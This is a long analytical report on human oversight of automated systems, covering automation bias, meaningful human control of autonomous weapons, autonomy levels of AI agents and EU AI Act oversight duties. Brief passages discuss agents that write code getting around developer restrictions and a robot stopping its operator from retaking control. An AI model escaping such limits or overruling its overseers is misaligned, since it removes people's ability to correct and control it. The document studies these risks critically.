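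The average combines gains and losses. Pairs tended to lose performance on decision tasks, such as spotting a fake review, and gain on creative tasks. The combination tended to beat both the person and the machine when people were better on their own, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the machine was better. A supervisor has to know when to overrule the machine, and people who are worse at a task are usually also worse at recognising a wrong answer to it.

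The invented pharmacy figures show how this can happen with a fairly good reviewer. Of 1,000 orders, the robot gets five wrong. The pharmacist catches four of those but also stops about ten good orders, or 1%. If she corrected the four but replaced the ten good orders with wrong ones, errors would rise from five to eleven. If she only delayed the stopped orders while she checked them again, one error would remain. A person who can only hold an action back is therefore much safer to add to a good machine than one who replaces its answer. Experiments that score every disagreement as right or wrong do not distinguish between these two roles.

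The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and the AI systems they used are now outdated. Current models are better than people at many more tasks, so human reviewers probably lower accuracy in more cases. People may still be useful as reviewers, because the errors that models still make may be ones that a person with local knowledge would notice at once.

Anthropic's tests directly compared Claude Code's classifier with human approvers of an AI agent's actions, and the classifier did better. Anthropic sells Claude Code and had a reason to show that it could ask users for approval less often. But the result fits the older research, since most requests that users see are probably harmless. That research may also explain why users reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual actions. A plan arrives once, in plain language, while the user is still thinking about the task, which is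 closer to the conditions under which people supervise well.

### Does mandatory oversight make things worse?

If people often fail to catch errors, a law that requires them to try may do harm. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do this job, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a biased risk score by pointing out that an official always makes the final decision, and keep using the score. When harm follows, the official gets the blame, although the agency chose the algorithm and a vendor built it.

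The Polish employment service fits this account, because an adviser blamed for a wrong classification would have been the person with the least power to prevent it. A test driver assigned to watch a self-driving car can end up in the same position, as happened after an Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then show evidence that the planned oversight works, with the public able to review both. He did not conclude that governments should remove the person and keep the algorithm. His proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which under most oversight rules only has to appoint somebody but would now need to know how many errors that person catches.

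Imperfect review can still prevent a great deal of harm, as the lower error rate among Michigan's human-reviewed fraud accusations suggests. Green could accept that and still object that a system whose accusations are wrong almost half the time even after review should not be in use, and that having a reviewer makes it easier to defend. His criticism is strongest when people use the reviewer to excuse a bad algorithm, and weaker when the machine works well, its errors are recognisable and the reviewer has time. An employer can partly control those conditions.

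### What improves supervision

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift. This keeps their skills in use and their knowledge of the process current. Experiments also support it as a way to keep operators attentive. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats occasionally returning control to the operator as an established way to prevent complacency. In the pharmacy, the robot could leave every twentieth order for a pharmacist to fill from scratch. At four minutes each, 50 such orders a day would take her more than three hours, so the hospital might choose fewer.

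Where manual work is too dangerous or too slow, operators have to train on simulators instead. A crude simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. Nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosis instead of a fixed response to each known fault. She also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

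The kind of training matters. The 2010 review found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, but people who have experienced a machine's failure behave differently with it afterwards. None of the 18 pooled experiments on degrees of automation included a failure in training, so participants were unprepared for the first one. Drivers took control one second faster at their second takeover request than at their first. Part of that gain may arise because drivers who have just had one request in a simulator expect another, and the gain may not last until a real failure a year later.

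Supervisors become complacent mainly because other tasks compete for their attention, so reducing those tasks helps. But a person who only watches a quiet screen will reach the half-hour limit on sustained attention. A sensible job therefore alternates short periods of watching, with few competing tasks, and other work. A pharmacist could review orders for 30 minutes and then spend an hour on the wards while a colleague takes over the screen.

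The takeover times for sound and vibration suggest that alerts help most when they do not depend on where the person is looking. People get confused when there are too many alerts, and Bainbridge warned against panels full of flashing red lights. She also noticed that automatic controls can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay normal until the controls can no longer compensate, and the operator then faces a crisis without any warning trend. She recommended that automatic systems report unusual corrections and fail obviously. A robot whose scale drifts should therefore raise an alarm when it starts correcting for the drift, even if every dose is still accurate.

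Better displays are a more disputed remedy. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, transparency, meaning that people can see what the automation is doing and why, could soften the effects of a failure without giving up the benefits of automation. In the pooled experiments, the type of display made no detectable difference to how people coped with a breakdown, but there were too few experiments to rule out an effect. Bainbridge also saw a drawback in transparency, because people can follow a computer's decisions in detail only if it works at a speed they can keep up with and uses a method they can understand, which may not be the best one available.

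Planted errors are useful for measuring how many faults a reviewer catches, but using them to keep her alert is risky. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She reported a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. A hospital can limit the damage by planting few errors, telling staff that it does so, and revealing each one immediately afterwards. It also has to make sure that no planted error can leave the pharmacy. At one planted error a day, it takes time to estimate the pharmacist's catch rate. If she catches 40 out of 50, her true rate is probably between two-thirds and nine-tenths.

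That same study shows that independent judgment takes more work. If the pharmacist has to choose a substitute before she sees the robot's proposal, she cannot simply agree with it, and any disagreement between the two shows which orders need a closer look. But she then does all the work she did before the robot arrived, plus the comparison. This makes sense for a small group of dangerous medicines or a random sample of orders, but doing it for every order would defeat the purpose of the robot.

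None of these measures is enough for the fastest failures. Bainbridge wrote that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, the response must be automatic. She said that if engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. She allowed one exception for somewhat slower failures, where a heavily practised response can give people time to think.

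### From experiments to people at work

Most of this evidence comes from people who do not do the job for a living. Of the 18 experiments on degrees of automation, 14 used students, one used Air Force staff who were new to the task, and only three used experts, such as pilots or air traffic controllers. The experts showed no clear difference, but three experiments are too few to settle the question. The 2010 review found that experts are also prone to complacency and bias, which is better evidence that professional experience does not eliminate either.

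Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic objection, that no number of experiments with simple tasks would allow an engineer to predict how a control-room crew will perform. They follow the sociologist Charles Perrow in holding that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts. This is a good reason not to assume that effects measured in a laboratory will be the same size in a power station. It is a weaker reason to doubt that unused skills fade or that busy people check reliable machines less, because those findings concern people and recur across very different tasks.

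For driving, the experiments can be partly compared with real use. Only five of the 129 takeover studies used a real car, but Liang and colleagues also cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from these reports, less than half the figure from the experiments. People may react faster in real driving because the danger is real. The people in the manufacturers' cars may also have been more alert than ordinary owners, who have no duty to report on the system and may have used it without trouble for months.

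Experiments probably make supervision look easier in one respect. A participant in an hour-long laboratory session meets at least one failure, because otherwise there would be nothing to measure, and knows that somebody is watching. A pharmacist may go weeks without seeing a serious error. But she knows her patients and colleagues, can telephone the ward, and usually has minutes to respond, while a driver has seconds. Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers.

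Working conditions can outweigh all of these differences. Participants in an experiment do not have a backlog of cases, a manager who dislikes overrides or a target for the number of notices they send. Staff of the Polish employment service and Robodebt had some or all of these, so a laboratory estimate of how many errors a careful person catches would have been far too high for them. An employer that wants a figure for its own staff has to measure it during ordinary shifts, with the usual workload and test faults nearly as rare as the real ones.

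## Where should substantial human control be kept?

People supervise reliable machines poorly, especially when there is a lot to supervise, so an organisation has to choose which decisions people should focus on. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers have proposed basing that choice on how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how predictable the machine is, and whether the decision affects someone's rights. Some decisions may also need a person's authority, however accurate the machine is.

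### The criteria and their reasons

Severity of harm is the most obvious criterion for keeping human control. *An Evaluation Schema for the Ethical Use of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Christen, Burri et al., 2017) provides a checklist for people who buy robots for armies, police forces and rescue services. It applies one set of criteria to every robot, because even a rescue robot can injure someone by accident, and a further set to robots designed to harm people or destroy things. The reviewer rates each criterion green, amber or red. No number of reds rules a robot out, but the more ambers and reds it gets, the stronger the buyer's justification has to be.

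Severe consequences alone don't show that a person should make a decision. A car should brake by itself in an emergency, even though the driver's life may depend on it. High stakes make a good reviewer more valuable, but they also increase the harm done by a reviewer who stops or delays the right action.

When a robot's action can't be undone, a person has to be involved before it takes effect. If the pharmacy robot sends a medicine that has no antidote, a pharmacist can help only by checking the order before the patient takes the medicine.

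A person who starts a machine controls what follows only if she can roughly foresee it. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, put predictability first in their list of what increases human control over a technology. They add that predictability depends on the machine's surroundings as well as its design, so people can sometimes regain control by simplifying the surroundings. For example, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, suggest separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. A hospital could similarly give its learning robot a short list of permitted substitutes.

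Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want human control wherever basic rights are at stake, including life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy. They point out that a transport accident or the abuse of personal data can affect someone's life as much as a military operation can. This criterion covers decisions that seem minor by the other criteria. For example, a wrong debt notice causes no physical injury and an agency can cancel it, but the recipient has a claim to an explanation and a hearing.

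Taken literally, the criterion covers almost everything, since every car journey endangers life and most software handles personal data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore vary the standard. They expect a care robot to respond to signs of distress more reliably than a robot in a shop.

The last criterion is whether a decision's authority depends on people making it. If software could predict every election result without error, a country that used the prediction instead of holding the vote would get the same winner, but she would have no right to govern because nobody had chosen her. A criminal sentence is similar if part of its purpose is for a community to hold one of its members to account through a judge.

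### Arguments from error and from legitimacy

One way to sort these arguments is to ask which would still apply to a machine that never made a mistake. The arguments from severity, irreversibility and unpredictability mostly would not, because they concern what happens when the machine is wrong. The argument from authority would still apply. The argument from rights would apply in part, because the machine would never violate a right by mistake, but the person affected might still be owed reasons from someone who could have decided otherwise.

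Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find three main objections to autonomous weapons in the literature. The first is that robots of the near future cannot make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as telling a combatant from a civilian. The second is that it is wrong in principle for a machine to control whether a human being lives or dies. The third is that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible when the machine kills unlawfully. Better machines could overcome the first objection but not the second. They would make unlawful killings rarer, but would not settle who is responsible for those that still happened.

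*Killer Robots* (2013), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, makes an argument of principle about the law itself. The British Ministry of Defence had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires at them without human approval. The ministry thought this would be legal if the drone's software correctly assessed the principles of humanitarian law. One of these principles is proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage.

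Article 36 replied that no formula determines when harm becomes excessive. A machine might calculate which bomb would do the least damage around a given target, but deciding whether the target is worth any civilian deaths takes moral judgment. Lawyers and governments disagree about such judgments, and the law develops through their arguments. Article 36 added that choosing to obey the law has value only for someone who could have disobeyed, and that nobody would want to deploy a machine that was free to commit war crimes.

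The point about judgment is strong, because even a machine that always agreed with a panel of experts would be copying a standard that people had to keep revising. The point about free choice is weaker from the perspective of a civilian near the target, who benefits from a lawful decision whether or not the decision-maker could have broken the law.

The two kinds of argument also lead to different rules. A rule based on errors should state what evidence would end it, such as a certain error rate in independent tests. A rule based on legitimacy should not depend on test results, so its supporters have to accept it even where machines perform better. For example, if software sentenced offenders more consistently than judges do, a country that kept its judges would have to accept some unfair sentences to have a person decide.

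### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known attempt to say how much control people should keep. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* traces the phrase to a 2013 report by Article 36. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 welcomed the promise but thought it too vague, because someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission, and such limits alone are not enough control.

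The group asked for control over each individual attack, and set three requirements:

- Information: the operator and planners know enough about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, the purpose of the mission and the likely effects of the weapon.
- Action: a human operator has to do something to start the attack.
- Accountability: the people who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

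An attack may include several targets, but Article 36 thought that human control would stop being meaningful if one approval covered several attacks that each needed separate consideration.

Roff and Moyes derive the concept of meaningful human control from two premises: people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them to, without understanding the situation, does not really have control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, similarly require informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon with trained operators. Much of this control therefore depends on work done long before a battle, such as testing and training.

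Meaningful human control does not require a person to fire every shot. In an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, someone who helped to develop the concept insists that it was always about processes and rules that people create and govern, not direct physical control. Roff and Moyes even allow another machine to make the timely intervention, and say that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days.

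The phrase "meaningful human control" is flexible enough that governments can support it without agreeing on much. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that international agreement extends only to the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. Roff and Moyes regard the vagueness as partly deliberate, since "meaningful" mainly signals that the parties still have to define the concept together.

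Anti-missile guns on ships show why "meaningful human control" needs a definition. They can fire at an incoming missile without a person approving the shot. According to Article 36, the case for their legality is that the operator understands what the sensors react to and controls where and for how long the system runs. If this counts as meaningful control, then people can exercise it before the machine has picked a target. If it doesn't, navies have been using weapons without meaningful control for years, and few people seem to object.

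*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* suggests that meaningful human control is the wrong demand, because it is often unclear whether a person or a machine should have a given role. It proposes meaningful human certification instead. This would shift effort towards testing weapons before use and suits machines that are too fast to supervise, but it can do little about circumstances that nobody thought to test.

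### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two conditions, tracking and tracing, that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. For example, a man may know that he ought to go out and help someone in the street, but if his fear of open spaces stops him from acting on that reason, he is not fully responsible for staying inside. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and apply Fischer and Ravizza's criteria to the whole process.

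Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The system must also respond correctly when circumstances change, so getting the right result is not enough. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs gave good results by detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

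The pharmacy robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose nearly all the patients allergic to a certain antibiotic have so far been on one ward, and the robot has learned not to send the antibiotic there. It has never sent the drug to an allergic patient, but it could do so when one arrives on another ward. Counting only past errors would miss this problem, so the hospital has to test the robot on cases that have not yet occurred.

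The reasons can come from someone other than the person using the machine. A driverless car should respond to the traffic laws that a legislature passed, even if the passenger wants to go faster. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers because she wants the military advantage of an unlawful attack, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control. She is culpable because the weapon did what she wanted. The use of a machine can therefore be unacceptable even when the machine is under meaningful human control.

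Tracing requires that the machine's behaviour lead back to at least one person involved in designing or using it. That person must be in a position to understand what the machine can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

The condition is not met when two people each have half of this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Although they intend no misuse, nobody is in a position to prevent an accident.

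A military regulation that names the commander as responsible would not solve this, because a commander can be given this duty without the understanding needed to carry it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before sending out an autonomous weapon. This includes how well the weapon could comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, whether the staff could switch it off immediately and how well its operators were trained.

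A machine with nobody watching could satisfy both conditions if it responded well to the relevant reasons and an engineer understood it and accepted responsibility for it. Substantial human control also requires a person who can change the outcome, for example by stopping the machine in time. This requirement matters most where designers cannot foresee which reasons will be relevant, because then only someone present can supply them.

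### A pilot who presses a button

Suppose a warning light comes on in a cockpit and the pilot, following the manual, presses a button that activates a system to steer the aircraft away from other planes. She has no idea how the system works or what it will do, but she is in the loop because it doesn't act until she presses the button.

The system may still meet the tracking condition. Everyone involved wants to avoid a collision, and if the system does this reliably in many different situations, it responds to that reason whether or not the pilot understands the system. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention that a pilot may overrule such a system when, for example, the pilot of the other plane has obviously overruled his. If the system cannot detect this and depends on its own pilot to notice, her ignorance prevents the aircraft from responding to a relevant fact.

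The pilot does not satisfy the tracing condition herself if she has had no chance to learn what the system does, but the condition requires only one suitable person. If an engineer at the manufacturer understands the system and knows that others will hold her responsible for its behavior in service, the aircraft can be under meaningful human control even though the pilot only presses a button. If the engineers assumed that airlines would train their pilots, and the airline assumed that pressing the button required no training, there may be no such person, and the aircraft then fails the condition even if it lands safely.

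The pilot may still deserve blame for something she did earlier. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink, even if he was too drunk to drive properly when it happened. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot similarly has a duty to check before flying, or to have others check, that the system will let her do what she ought to do. If she skipped the course that explained the system, she is responsible because of that choice. If nobody offered a course, or the manufacturer made the system impossible to examine, responsibility lies with whoever should have offered the course or with the manufacturer.

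A button is therefore weak evidence of human control. Having one did not give the pilot control, and an engineer who never touches it may have more. But the result also shows a weakness in the theory, because passengers who hear that their plane is under meaningful human control would probably expect someone on board to know what the plane is doing.

### The dispute over lethal force

The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is that they kill a person without any human having considered whether that person should die. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes life-and-death decisions as a power previously reserved for humans.

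An obvious objection is that soldiers often kill without considering their victims individually. An artillery crew, for example, may fire at a map reference and never learn who was there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it too. Otherwise, defenders of the dignity argument must explain what is wrong with killing by machine in particular. *Robots and Respect* concedes that the claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves has weaker theoretical foundations than critics have sometimes maintained, but concludes that those foundations are strong enough to support a prohibition.

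The accountability argument is that someone must be able to answer for an unlawful killing. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend the use of autonomous weapons within just war theory, which concerns when and how it is right to fight. They argue that the crucial question is whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, not whether someone is responsible for its killings. On this view, a machine that exposed civilians to less risk could be permissible even if nobody was to blame for its rare mistakes. That is plausible for real accidents, but it gives armies less reason to find out whether a killing was an accident.

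In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons may eventually behave more ethically than soldiers actually do in battle. One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. Even an imperfect machine would reduce civilian deaths if it did better than soldiers, and Arkin says in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* that there might then be a moral imperative to use it.

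Arkin calls the present number of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable", but he does not regard autonomous weapons as a complete solution. He would use them only in specialised missions, such as countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, and in high-intensity wars between states. In such missions, a machine would need only what he calls bounded morality, which means keeping to moral standards in the situations it was designed for. He prefers a moratorium to an outright ban while researchers find out whether such machines can reduce civilian deaths.

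Arkin's argument is a good answer to the claim that machines will always make more mistakes than soldiers, but it is a hypothesis about future machines. Arkin also compares machines with soldiers within a given mission, while total deaths depend on how often armies attack as well. If a machine halves the civilian deaths per attack, but commanders order three times as many attacks because they no longer risk their own soldiers, civilian deaths rise by half.

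Arkin's argument does not refute the dignity argument, but if the machine did spare more civilians, anyone who insisted on a human decision would have to accept that some people would die as a result. Some supporters of a prohibition would accept this, much as many people reject torture even where it might save lives. Others oppose these weapons mainly because they expect more civilian deaths, and they would have a reason to change their minds if Arkin were right.

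An army could get part of the benefit without having to settle the question of dignity if it used the machine only as a veto. A soldier would still make every decision to fire, but the weapon would block the shot if it detected a child or a protected building. This would use the machine for restraint, where Arkin thinks it has the advantage. But soldiers could become careless if they came to assume that any shot the weapon didn't block was permissible.

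### The dispute over AI agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case against fully autonomous software that has no weapons. The researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and distinguish five levels by how much of a program's behaviour a model controls. At the first level, the model only produces text. At the second, it chooses between branches that the programmer wrote. At the third, it picks tools and decides how to use them, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

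They reviewed research and product descriptions, identified 14 values that agents may affect, and considered how each changes as autonomy increases. Some benefits grow with autonomy, such as assistance and efficiency, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. For example, an agent with access to a bank account so it can shop for its user could also empty the account. They conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. They would apply the same limit to artificial general intelligence if anyone builds it.

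Their argument is most convincing on security. At the four lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may get around such restrictions in ways the developers did not foresee. This risk falls under the criterion of unpredictability, and a low error rate in past tasks is little reassurance against it.

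They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems. The case supports human control where people have, as they did here, other sources of information and enough time to consult them. An officer who saw only the faulty display might well have believed it.

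The paper is less clear about what it would forbid. Its text defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but the highest level in its table only requires the model to create and run new code. A coding agent such as Claude Code is therefore fully autonomous under the table's definition even if its user approves every command, but not under the text's definition if it runs in a sandbox that it cannot leave.

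The narrower definition is easier to defend, because programmers clearly benefit from agents that write and run code, while the benefits of an agent with no outer limits are much harder to identify. But under that definition, the paper's title rules out far less than it seems to. The review of values cannot settle the matter, because it shows whether each risk and benefit rises with autonomy but not by how much.

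There is a case for giving agents more autonomy where their errors do little harm or can be reversed. If the system keeps old versions of files, a person can fix an agent's occasional mistake in less time than it would take to approve every change. The main complication is scale. An agent that misfiles one document in a thousand does little harm in a small office, but if it handles a million documents, someone has to find the thousand it misfiled.

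The case for human control is more controversial where people make more errors than machines. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that hunger or lack of sleep does not change how agents treat customers, although the models behind them can be inconsistent for other reasons. Supervisors tend to lower the accuracy of machines that outperform them, so an approval rule that exists only to catch errors loses its purpose in such cases.

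It may sometimes make sense for a machine to take control from a person. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), summarising recommendations by a French commission on research ethics, ask researchers to specify when this is allowed or required. They also ask whether a robot should stop its operator from retaking control when workload, stress or emotion has impaired the operator's judgment. They leave the question open, which is sensible because a robot that wrongly judged its operator unfit would shut out the person best placed to correct it. A short takeover in conditions that people defined in advance, such as when two aircraft are about to collide, is much easier to justify than a general power to overrule people who seem upset.

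### Where the positions agree and divide

The table compares what follows in particular cases if only the number and cost of errors matter, and if dignity or legitimacy matters as well:

| Case | If only errors matter | If dignity or legitimacy matters too |
|---|---|---|
| A car brakes for an obstacle | The machine acts, because a person is too slow | The same |
| A ship's gun fires at an incoming missile | The machine acts, within an area and period that a person sets | The same |
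| An agent edits files that anyone can restore | The machine acts, and a person checks samples | The same |
| An agent can run any code it writes, without outer limits | People keep the limits, because nobody can test what it might do | The same |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody can recover | A person approves, unless tests show that approval adds errors | The same, if nobody else's rights are involved |
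| A court sentences an offender | Whoever makes fewer errors decides | A judge decides |
| A weapon attacks people | The machine may decide if it spares more civilians | A person decides |

The two sides agree on more cases than their papers' titles suggest. Arkin wants autonomous weapons only in limited missions, and Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous agents. For both sides, an operator who presses a button without understanding what it does would serve no purpose, since she prevents no errors and makes no real decision.

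They disagree about cases where a machine would be more accurate than a person and someone's life, liberty or standing depends on the decision. More accurate tests can show how many errors a society would have to accept to keep a human making the decision, but they can't resolve the disagreement.

Even then, people can keep control of some decisions and leave others to the machine. If a machine decided disability benefit claims with half as many errors as the agency's staff, the agency could let it grant claims by itself but require an official to decide every refusal after hearing from the claimant. A wrong grant costs the agency money, but a wrong refusal could leave a disabled person without her income. A person who is refused also has a stronger claim than one whose claim is granted to hear the reasons from someone with the power to change the decision.

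## What do laws and treaties require?

In the European Union, an agency that used software to decide disability claims would have to comply with two laws on human control. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act does not cover military systems. The general law of war and national policies apply to autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on a treaty specific to them.

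### What an overseer must be able to do

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, which must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

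Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context, though the article has no scale for measuring autonomy. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a stop button, or specify measures for the deployer, such as a maximum number of cases per reviewer.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

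| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and detect malfunctions | How many malfunctions she has to detect |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | What to do if awareness does not help |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly, using the available tools | Whether those tools show the reasons for the output |
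| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How long she has to decide |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt | How soon she must be able to do so |

Clause (b) names automation bias, which few laws do, but its remedy is weak, because training and instructions do not reliably remove that bias.

The list's larger omission is time. It covers information and power fairly well, but a reviewer with ten seconds per case could formally have all five abilities. The best argument that this breaks the law is the word "effectively" in the first paragraph, since nobody can effectively oversee decisions they have no time to read. Courts have not yet had to decide how strict a standard the word sets, because the duty does not apply yet.

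The meaning of "in use" is also unclear. A pharmacist who reads the robot's log every morning oversees it during the months it is in service, but not while it is packing doses. Clause (e) suggests that someone must be available while the system runs, at least where stopping it would prevent harm.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

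The rule helps only if the two people judge independently. Suppose each recognises 80% of false matches. Only 4% of false matches get past both people if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20% do if the second person always agrees with the first. The word "separately" suggests that the checks should be independent. However, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a recital (an explanatory passage in the law's preamble) allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. A junior officer could therefore confirm a match that her superior has just accepted.

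The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### The deployer's duties

A well-designed stop button is of little use if nobody competent is watching, so the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Three of the four conditions of substantial control now have a clear basis in the Act: information in Article 14, competence in Article 26, and power in both. The fourth, time, is covered only if it counts as part of the "support" in Article 26.

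Article 26's requirement of authority could matter in cases like the Polish employment service, where some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. An adviser who is not allowed to use her right to override arguably lacks that authority.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If those logs record reviewers' decisions, an inspector could see from them how many cases each reviewer handled and how often each disagreed with the system.

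Employers have to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. For many systems, the deployer also has to tell people that the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The article gives some control to authorities outside the deployer. Police who use biometric identification on recorded material to search for a particular suspect generally have to request authorisation within 48 hours from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the system's output. An outside judge does not share the police's workload or targets, so she may be a better check than a second officer.

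But the deployer remains free to organise its own resources, and Article 26 sets no maximum workload. Unless the provider's instructions include one, an employer can assign a single reviewer 1,000 cases a day and argue that it has complied.

### New dates and older systems

These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The amending law sets two dates:

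- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) mentions recruitment, credit scoring, education, law enforcement and the administration of justice among them.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Legislators said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. Once the EU has officially published a harmonised standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The new dates will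 not move automatically if the standards are late again.

A high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so is every later unit of the same type and model. If a company sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can still sell identical copies in 2029 without designing them for human oversight. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but a private employer's old system has no such deadline.

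The Omnibus also changed the rules for machinery. If the hospital's pharmacy robot is legally a machine with a high-risk AI component, its requirements will come from the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must amend that regulation by 2 August 2028 to reflect Article 14 and the other design requirements, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. The manufacturer would have to design the robot so that people can oversee it, but the hospital's duty to assign a competent pharmacist would have to come from another law. A robot that counts as a medical device could still fall under both Article 14 and Article 26.

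National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act. They received their powers on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start in practice only once each country has set up its authority. For most uses in Annex III, providers assess their own products before selling them, so an authority may not look closely at a system's oversight until someone complains or gets hurt.

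### Decisions by software alone

The GDPR already applies, and the law firm Noerr summarises its Article 22(1) as a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects for the person. Refusing someone a loan can have such an effect, while recommending a film normally would not.

The article allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. A human might therefore become involved only after the decision, and only if the person asks.

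European data protection authorities said in guidelines adopted in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. Human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and does more than make a token gesture.

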